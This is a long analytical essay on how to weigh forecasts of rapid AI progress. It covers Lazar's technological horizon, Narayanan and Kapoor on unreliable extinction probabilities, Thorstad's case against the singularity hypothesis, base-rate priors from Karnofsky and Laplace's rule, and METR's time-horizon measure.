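The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks people can anticipate AI responsibly if they limit how far ahead they look. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar (2025) defines a "technological horizon" that contains the possible worlds people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and society. A scenario falls within the horizon if its AI systems are plausible extensions of today's and its institutions are roughly the present ones. An ethicist working inside the horizon identifies features of a system that would make particular harms or benefits more likely, so that designers can act on them, but doesn't try to predict how everything will turn out.

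One of his examples is AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of tasks without direct supervision. A few large platform companies already hold considerable power over their users, and he expects power to become more concentrated if those companies supply the agents. He doesn't claim this is inevitable.

Lazar cites the case of machine-learning systems that discriminate against minorities as evidence that anticipation works. Researchers warned about these systems early and proposed remedies, and the harm so far has been smaller than readers of that literature might have feared. Lazar credits the researchers, and he may be right, but another possible explanation is that the fears were exaggerated, and he offers no comparison that would distinguish the two.

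Lazar rejects the complaint that future risks distract people from present ones. He argues that attention depends on politics, among other things, and that whether one cause takes support away from another is an empirical question. That seems right about public attention but less convincing about how an individual ethicist spends their time, which is closer to what Nordmann and Rip had in mind. Lazar also says that conditional projections can't plausibly add to hype. Nordmann's examples count against this, since many of them began as sound conditionals and went wrong when somebody repeated them without the condition.

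For Lazar, whether A lies inside the horizon depends on whether "transformative" AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society, will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will still look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He thinks both are true, while accepting that reasonable experts disagree, and sees a non-trivial prospect of such AI within a decade of 2025. Nordmann had called human-level AI by 2050 incredible. Their disagreement shows that a rule against incredible scenarios depends heavily on who judges credibility, and when.

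A's early date appears to put it inside the horizon, even if it also makes A improbable. If AI systems are doing months-long research unaided by the end of 2028, today's companies will probably have built them, using methods developed from today's, under governments much like the present ones.

B is a more borderline case. An ethicist can usefully ask how the first months of progress several times faster would affect safety testing. After a few years of such progress, the systems might no longer resemble today's, and the institutions might have changed too. Lazar compares forecasting a world of unconstrained scientific progress to predicting what would happen if someone asked a genie for infinite wishes. A forecaster can therefore have good grounds for discussing A and the early part of B, but poor grounds for describing in detail what comes later.

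### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object only to governments relying on probability estimates of existential risk, not to academics or companies making them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: derive it from past cases, derive it from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

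Past cases help estimate a risk when they resemble the new one. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers in the same city. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which set the insurer picks, but that is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to match with earlier ones, and extinction by AI is harder still. People have tried using extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

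A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. No human has seen an asteroid impact big enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases. Physicists can estimate, partly from nuclear test data, how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are far shakier than the astronomers', and their estimates don't address whether people could control such a system.

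That leaves judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and experienced forecasters ("superforecasters") spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
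|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight. Among the AI experts, the upper quartile is 48 times the lower. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Their written reasons contained little quantitative modelling, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought most resembled ordinary people's speculation.

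These estimates differ too much for any one of them to be presented as a finding, but that is no reason to think the true risk is near the bottom of the table. A minister who gave the two medians equal weight would put the risk at about 1.7%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a well-founded estimate of even 1% would justify drastic measures.

### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that past success is enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain her probability estimate. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting human extinction from AI, and that the usual scoring methods barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate very small risks.

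Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports them exactly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to an event whose real chance is one in a million. Their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), her average extra penalty on a question with true probability p below 0.01 is (0.01 − p)². Averaged over all questions, this comes to 0.01³/3, or about three ten-millionths, which is tiny compared with the variation due to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the exact forecaster would need about a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of scoring better. The number falls to about a hundred million with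 the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

Those huge numbers depend on the two women answering different questions, so that one may get luckier questions than the other. If they answered the same questions, they would tie on all but the least likely events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. A simpler check is to look at all the events to which one forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 1% was the right probability for 300 such events, and the events were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, when there are plenty of small risks to ask about. Their first reply still holds, because 300 good forecasts of bank failures and earthquakes would be little evidence of how well she forecasts AI risks.

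They also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives an event a probability of zero and then sees it happen suffers an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a figure from the higher end of her range. They explain in a note, though, that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million, she should report about 1%. A minister weighing costs against benefits would want the same figure, so in that case the scoring rule hasn't made her forecast misleading.

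Narayanan and Kapoor list several more reasons why estimates may be too high. For instance, people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons why estimates may be too low, but find them less persuasive and set them aside. They say the burden of evidence is asymmetric because people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who must defend a proposal, but anyone who wants an accurate estimate has to correct errors in both directions.

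### Justifying a policy to people who disagree

The asymmetry comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify, it imposes a loss on everyone who would have used them. It owes those people an explanation, and a forecaster's 3% probability estimate isn't enough.

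This argument differs from a complaint about accuracy because it could succeed even if the 3% figure were correct. It relies on a distinction between what a state does and what it allows. People put at risk by a dangerous technology could also say that they reasonably reject the belief that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. Many people accept that for small risks but doubt it for very large ones, and how much the stakes should change the standard of proof is a separate dispute.

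A reader who commented on the essay asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. The essay states that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, with the argument for this to come later. But that is also a forecast about existential risk, and it has no better reference class than other such forecasts. If nobody can estimate the risk with or without the restrictions, nobody can be confident that the restrictions raise it.

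In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander named a cruder version of this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Someone argues that nobody can predict how a new technology will turn out, and concludes that it will be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue this way. They say that governments should do something about existential risk, and they largely agree with Alexander that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event. Politicians who quote them may be less careful. A minister who stops listening to forecasts will still act on an implicit estimate of the risk, and she will find it harder to notice if that estimate is wrong.

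Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who commented wanted them to help if the risk is high as well. Some measures might do both. If a government required AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems do unaided, it would get early warning if A were coming and lose little if A never happened.

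The minister can also ask for more than a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on why two forecasts with the same probability can call for different policies. The forecasts may differ in how well evidence supports them or in how much reasonable people disagree about them. Suppose two advisers each give A a 20% chance. The first doesn't expect to learn anything important in the next year. The second thinks that a planned test will probably lower her estimate to 5%, but has a one in three chance of raising it to 50%. Her forecast gives the minister a reason to put off expensive decisions until after the test, which wouldn't be clear from the 20% figure alone.

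### Capability forecasts are a different case

Nearly all of this concerns extinction, whereas A is a dated claim about a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such claims differently. They think forecasting AI milestones is achievable and useful, because milestones arrive often enough to compare forecasts with results. Someone's success in predicting several milestones is evidence that she will predict the next one well. They also ask for less justification when a forecast supports a modest policy, such as preparing for economic disruption.

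Narayanan and Kapoor worry that milestones are vague. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI system can pass an exam without being able to do the job the exam is supposed to test for.

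Lazar cites *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the point that research often takes a long time to become products and services, which would give governments more time to wait and see. He replies that companies can now send a new model to billions of people in a software update. Slow adoption matters less for A than for how soon B would affect hospitals, schools or factories, because the companies that build AI systems can use them for their own research before anyone else has them.

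The case against extinction probabilities is therefore no reason to avoid estimating A. In January 2029 people will be able to score the forecasts against what AI systems did, if somebody has written down beforehand what counts as a months-long project and how much human help is too much. The referee can fairly insist on those definitions now.

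## The view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence

The referee also has another reason for demanding strong evidence: he thinks that A (unaided months-long AI research by the end of 2028) and B (much faster AI progress) would be so unlike anything in the past that moderate evidence can't make them credible. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this principle famous with the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence".

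Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior. On this reading, the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' rule, because a claim with a low prior needs strong evidence to become credible.

Evidence can be strong without being dramatic. Suppose a lottery draws one of a million numbers, and a newspaper prints the winner correctly 99% of the time. Before opening the paper, a reader gives the number 417,203 a one-in-a-million chance of having won. After seeing it in print, she should be 99% sure that it won, because if another number had won, the paper would have had to make a mistake and then pick this number out of 999,999 wrong ones. The forecaster likewise needs a result that would be very improbable if A were false, and that result could be quite dull.

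### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad uses the principle against a bolder claim than B, the singularity hypothesis. He states it as the claim that AI systems will improve their own intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and humanity's fate depends on them.

With ordinary growth of 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date. In a model by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

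Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that this is an extraordinary claim, so advocates need to do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. They also have to show that it would last, because fast growth often levels off. Demographers now expect world population to level off, for example, though a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

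His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Stricter safety rules may explain part of the fall in drug approvals, but the pattern appears in many fields.

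Computer chips are the closest case to AI. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep up this pace rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty as human researchers, because it comes from the problem and not from who is working on it.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

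The fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

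This last argument depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo ratings used for chess and Go, a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Thorstad challenges advocates to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess would qualify. He could fairly reply that advocates would still have to explain why better odds at chess bring godlike powers.

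A reader should also avoid counting the same facts twice. Sustained accelerating growth seems extraordinary largely because ideas run out and bottlenecks appear in most fields. A reader who has already given the hypothesis a low prior for those reasons shouldn't lower her estimate again when Thorstad lists them separately.

### Why Chalmers and Bostrom fall short

Thorstad says his reasons place the burden of proof on advocates of an intelligence explosion, though they don't rule one out. He examines whether the two best-known philosophical defences of the idea meet that burden.

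Chalmers's proportionality thesis ties the ability to design intelligent systems to intelligence. As evidence, he argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability in the way Chalmers needs.

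Bostrom's defence uses a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose AI systems do the design work, so that effort rises in proportion to their intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², which gives hyperbolic growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the rate is constant, which gives linear growth and no intelligence explosion.

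Bostrom argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI system more intelligent, falls over time. He supported this by supposing that AI capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that more transistors do not amount to more intelligence, and that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold.

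Bostrom also described several ways in which recalcitrance might be low. Engineers might streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad thinks these could plausibly produce a burst of progress, but sees no reason to think the burst would last. Bostrom's other suggestions were that one clever software insight might be enough, or that systems might use their growing general reasoning ability to improve themselves. Thorstad says these only restate the hypothesis.

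Thorstad's criticisms of Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments seem right, so those arguments give a reader little reason to move from a low prior. But when an argument fails, the reader returns to the probability she gave the claim before she heard it. Thorstad therefore still needs his own five reasons to persuade her that this probability should be low.

### Harder doublings that come faster

In a blog post, Thorstad wrote that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, even once AI systems do all the research. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of his paper on the subject, replied that this doesn't follow, because the available research might grow faster than the difficulty does. The commenter noted that the paper avoids this mistake.

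Suppose each doubling of capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do in a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9 and 6.75, and the infinite series of doublings takes 48 months in total. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the times are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. In this simple model, progress accelerates if the research required grows by a factor of less than two with each doubling.

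Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 under Moore's law, while research effort rose eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more research than the one before, far less than twice as much. If AI systems had done that research, and their number had doubled with every doubling of chip capacity, the doublings would have come faster and faster. But nobody could have built the factories quickly enough, so Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is better than his objection about diminishing returns.

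The calculation also assumes that twice as much computing gives twice as much research. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author make this their default assumption in *Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 reply to Thorstad and other critics. When the co-author announced the paper on an online forum, a critic objected that copies of one AI system are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. The co-author answered that copies of an imaginary researcher called Ava could work on different tasks and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans must settle for less and less talented ones. The critic replied that a few copies of Ava would help, but that a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". Who is right probably depends on the work, since five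 copies of a system can run five experiments at once but may not have better ideas than one.

The measurements so far don't settle whether growth would accelerate. Progress accelerates if capability doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, and slows if it doubles less than once. In the same discussion, the critic pointed out that the paper had misreported an earlier estimate of this figure, and the co-author agreed that the range should be 0.82 to 2.42, not 0.082 to 2.42. The corrected range includes values both above and below 1.

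Davidson and his co-author also distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they say is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Haimes, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad rejected this kind of move without naming anyone who had made it. He said the weak hypothesis is an entirely different claim, that AI will become more intelligent but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or by orders of magnitude beyond humans. He acknowledged that some researchers had built models that challenge his conclusion, but said he had more often met replies that fall back on the weak hypothesis.

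Thorstad is entitled to hold people to what they originally claimed, but by the same reasoning, his case against the strong hypothesis doesn't necessarily count against B, which is only the claim that progress becomes several times faster. He writes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge". Even in his example of a bottleneck, a tenfold speed-up is possible. To refute B with the bottleneck argument, a critic would have to show that a large part of AI research can't go faster. If AI systems can speed up only half of it, the whole can never go more than twice as fast.

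### How low the prior should be

Thorstad does not give a numerical prior for the singularity hypothesis, but the amount of evidence its advocates need depends heavily on that number. To raise the hypothesis to a probability of 20%, they need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25 if the prior is 1%, and about 250,000 if the prior is one in a million.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to work out where such priors come from. He was defending his forecasts of AI systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave such systems a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

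Karnofsky found it reasonable that people's first response was to call the claim too wild. He suggested that they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim improbable. When a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, for example, people think of the many start-ups whose founders hoped for the same and were wrong, so she has to explain what makes hers different. Karnofsky looked for the equivalent of those other start-ups in the case of AI.

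### This century among all centuries

Karnofsky claimed a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history. The obvious objection is that there are a lot of centuries. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which makes 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is less than 1 in 10 million.

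Karnofsky replied that we already know this century is unusual. Anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years should think that people alive today are among the earliest humans, and the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that humans would found a lasting civilisation across the galaxy in the next 100 centuries, which gives an average century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for its launch. By his own account, this was still too low by a factor of about a hundred. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, the lower end of his range, he needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176.

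He also distrusted any reasoning that would lead people who do live in the most important century to deny it. This is a weak objection, because if people in a thousand centuries all follow the rule and one group is wrong, that is the error rate to expect from a prior of 1 in 1,000. The rule would be bad only if no evidence could overcome it, as when a lottery winner refuses to believe she has won even with the winning ticket in her hand.

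This prior hardly applies to A. Someone can expect AI systems to do months-long research projects in 2028 without believing that this century is the most important one or holding any view about the galaxy. A referee who gives A a one-in-a-thousand chance because there are many centuries is using a prior meant for a different claim.

### Years of effort so far

A more relevant starting point is how long people have been trying. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. If she starts by treating every possible daily chance of sunrise as equally likely, after n sunrises in a row the chance that the sun fails to rise the next day is 1/(n + 2).

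The same rule applies to attempts that keep failing. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2021 researchers had been trying for 65 years. After 65 years of failure, the chance of failing again in the next year is 66/67. If they fail that year too, the chance becomes 67/68, and so on up to 80/81 in the fifteenth year. Most terms cancel when these fractions are multiplied, leaving a 66/81 chance of failing in all 15 years. The chance of success within 15 years is then 15/81, or about 18.5%.

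*Semi-informative Priors*, an Open Philanthropy report that Karnofsky summarised, used an extended version of this method. It estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from how many years people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested and the fact that they had not yet succeeded, leaving out nearly everything else about AI. Its best guess in 2021 was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. It gave 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

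The best guess is less than half of Laplace's figure. Laplace's rule starts from an implausible place, because with n = 0 it gives a 1 in 2 chance of success in the very first year. Hardly anyone should have thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 1957. If f is the chance of success in the first year, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures becomes

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

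With f at 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Lower values of f give much lower answers for the 15 years from 2021:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance that all of the first 65 years fail | Chance of success in the next 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 16.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 8.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 1.4% |

A first-year chance of about 1 in 108 would give 8%. The report considered more than calendar years, so its best guess needn't match that exact figure, but a more sensible starting chance is enough to explain a gap of this size. The table also shows why 65 years of failure are weak evidence that AGI is centuries away. Someone who gave AGI a 1 in 100 chance in the first year, 1956, would have thought it more likely than not that there would be no success by 2021.

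Counting research effort instead of years raises the estimate again. Fifteen years is less than a quarter of 65, but if the amount of research had always doubled every ten years and continued to do so, researchers would do about 1.8 times as much work in the next 15 years as in all previous years combined. Karnofsky noted that the start date matters little when effort is counted this way. Even if people had been working towards AGI since the start of civilisation, much of the total effort would still lie in the coming decades.

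These figures were for 2021, and the same formula gives much lower ones for A's deadline. For a forecaster in 2026 who assumes that AGI has not yet arrived and allows about two more years, Laplace's rule gives 2/73, or 2.7%, and a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 1.2%. A is at least as likely as AGI by the same date, because AGI would include the ability described in A. To get from these priors to an even chance of AGI, the forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of between about 36 and 85. That is a lot of evidence, but the calculation leaves out everything researchers have learned about how well AI systems perform, which she can also use.

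### Long-run economic growth

Economic growth is another source of the "too wild" response. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky's forecast implies that growth might reach 100% a year or more. If AI were about to cause this, growth should perhaps be speeding up already, but in the richest countries it has been stagnating.

Karnofsky replied that steady growth is a recent pattern. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and a model that projects the whole history forward predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warned against relying on those dates, partly because the model can't fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. Another Open Philanthropy report concluded that both explosive growth (over 30% a year) and stagnation were plausible this century.

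The commenter on *Summary* used the same history against Thorstad, arguing that if economic growth has been hyperbolic over the long run, the claim that this pattern will roughly continue isn't extraordinary, and a large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it. Another participant answered that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, and that history shows a few jumps from slower to faster growth. Both can fit a curve to the same data, but they disagree about whether acceleration is the economy's normal state and the past two centuries are a pause, or whether steady growth is normal and a jump has happened only a few times in thousands of years.

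Recent economic growth supports the sceptics. A critic of Karnofsky observed that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its annual growth rate fell from about 6% to about 3%. Earlier in history, growth usually sped up over that many doublings. Karnofsky strongly agreed that this should count. He said that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%, and that his higher estimate came from evidence about AI itself.

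He also admitted that the argument from steady growth made him especially sceptical about forecasts for 2036 or earlier, which would include A. But the argument applies more directly to what happens after B than to B itself. AI research could go several times faster inside a few companies for a year or two before anyone noticed a change in world economic growth.

Karnofsky also considered the history of AI hype and found too few separate waves of over-optimism about human-level AI to justify a very heavy burden of proof. He was not a neutral judge of any of these priors, since his own organisation produced most of the analyses he relied on. But the economic and effort-based priors are high enough that good evidence can overcome them. A referee who wants the forecaster to overcome a one-in-a-million prior should say which set of past cases it comes from.

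### Häggström's mirror image

All of these arguments assume that the forecaster is the one who has to overcome a prior. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, questioned this in 2017 after a dispute with two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. They had criticised him and Bostrom for worrying about superintelligence. None of them thought that human intelligence depended on a divine spark, and Häggström had the impression that they all accepted superintelligence as possible in principle. He therefore stated the disagreement as a choice between two hypotheses:

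- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is within reach by 2100, if progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, his colleagues Lappin and Dubhashi treated H1 as true until someone builds a superintelligence. He compared this to a careless use of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. Similarly, a working superintelligence would refute H1, and Lappin and Dubhashi dismissed anything less as showing a "mere logical possibility". When Häggström mentioned a proposal to scan a human brain and copy its structure onto faster hardware, they dismissed it by citing a single potential complication.

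Häggström then imagined an opponent who dislikes H1 as much as his colleagues disliked H2. This opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be some obstacle, such as a mathematical proof that no method of finding such a system is better than blind search. He will take H2 as true until somebody shows what the obstacle is. Häggström did not claim that H2 was true, but he thought both demands equally arbitrary and wanted people to treat the hypotheses symmetrically.

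An online discussion a week earlier prompted Häggström to write this. Someone had asked Dubhashi whether even a fairly small chance of H2 deserved attention, given the stakes. Dubhashi replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero chance that a particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments for why that chance was small, and that nobody had done the same for superintelligence. This is a good reply, because the physicists show that people can defend a claim that a catastrophe is very improbable without waiting to see whether it happens.

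In practice, the burden may fall more heavily on people who are worried about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in Lex Fridman podcast interviews. Guests gave an average of 5.85 premises for a pessimistic conclusion and 5.47 for an optimistic one. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue more fully, though the difference is less than half a premise. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. More facts about today's AI systems may therefore change few minds unless each side first says what it would expect to see if it were wrong.

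Häggström is right that both sides owe reasons, but that doesn't mean both hypotheses deserve the same probability. He claimed only that it isn't obvious in advance which is more plausible. Equal odds can't be the general rule for claims with a deadline. If "AGI by 2050" and "AGI by 2100" each had a 50% chance merely because nobody had proved or disproved them, there would be no chance of AGI arriving between those dates. The same would be true of any other pair of deadlines.

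The symmetry is weaker still for A, which has to come true by the end of 2028. Before looking at any evidence about AI, the referee can point out that most attempts at difficult things don't succeed in a given two-year period. That gives him a reason to start well below 50%, and the forecaster has no equally general reason to start above it. But this argument only concerns the date. To claim that AI systems will never do such research, the referee has to identify an obstacle that would prevent it.

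## The view that a trend stands until someone shows why it will break

The forecaster can answer the referee's general doubt about two-year deadlines with evidence about AI itself. AI systems have improved at a measurable rate for years, and if that rate continues, A (unaided months-long AI research by the end of 2028) looks roughly on schedule. Forecasting by assuming that a measured rate of change will continue is called trend extrapolation. Its defenders often add that the trend is the default, so the burden of proof is on anyone who expects it to break.

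### Moore's law in 1995

Two people debating online when AGI would arrive argued over whether a trend should be expected to continue until someone shows why it will break. The one who expected AGI fairly soon asked what someone should have believed about Moore's law in 1995. This debater argued that it was a confident prediction to say chips would keep improving at the same rate, but that anyone who said they wouldn't had the greater burden of proof.

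The history of computer chips supports this view well. By 1995, the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling for more than twenty years as engineers got around one problem after another. Anyone who predicted that the doublings would stop by 2000 had to assume that an obstacle the engineers couldn't get around would appear within five years, while anyone who predicted more doublings had to assume only that things would go on as before. The doublings continued for about two more decades.

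The other debater, who doubted that AGI was near, replied that Moore's law will end because nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom, and that we can estimate roughly when. The smallest features on a 1995 chip were more than a thousand atoms across. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, their width halves every four, so it takes about 40 years to get from a thousand atoms to one. In 1995, that was a good reason to expect the trend to break by the 2030s, but not by 2000. A critic who names a limit should also say how far away it is.

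Moore's law is also an unusually favourable example. Investment in chips grew fairly steadily, and the law was so well known that the industry could use it as a target, which may have helped make it come true.

The doubter also demanded that forecasters who change their odds say what evidence changed them. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance to AGI being more than 15 years away, and five years later she gives a 50% chance to AGI within 10 years. Both forecasts concern the same date. Her odds on AGI by that date have risen from 20:80 to 50:50, so she must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4, and she should be able to say what it was. The ratio is a little higher if she had thought AGI might arrive in the five years that have since passed. If she had put 5 of her original 20 percentage points on those years, their passing without AGI left her odds at 15:80, and she needs a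 ratio of about 5.3 to reach even odds.

This demand is fair and not very hard to meet, since a single surprising result could be enough. The priors based on years of effort required much stronger evidence. When the doubter pressed for evidence, the other debater said that AI agents could already do almost all human mental work, weighted by the time people spend on it, or were a few doublings away from doing so on a chart published by METR. The doubter asked why that chart implied anything about scientific discovery.

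### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its chart shows each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long skilled people take to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses estimates.

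METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

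The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Adding more of the same work doesn't make a task longer. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

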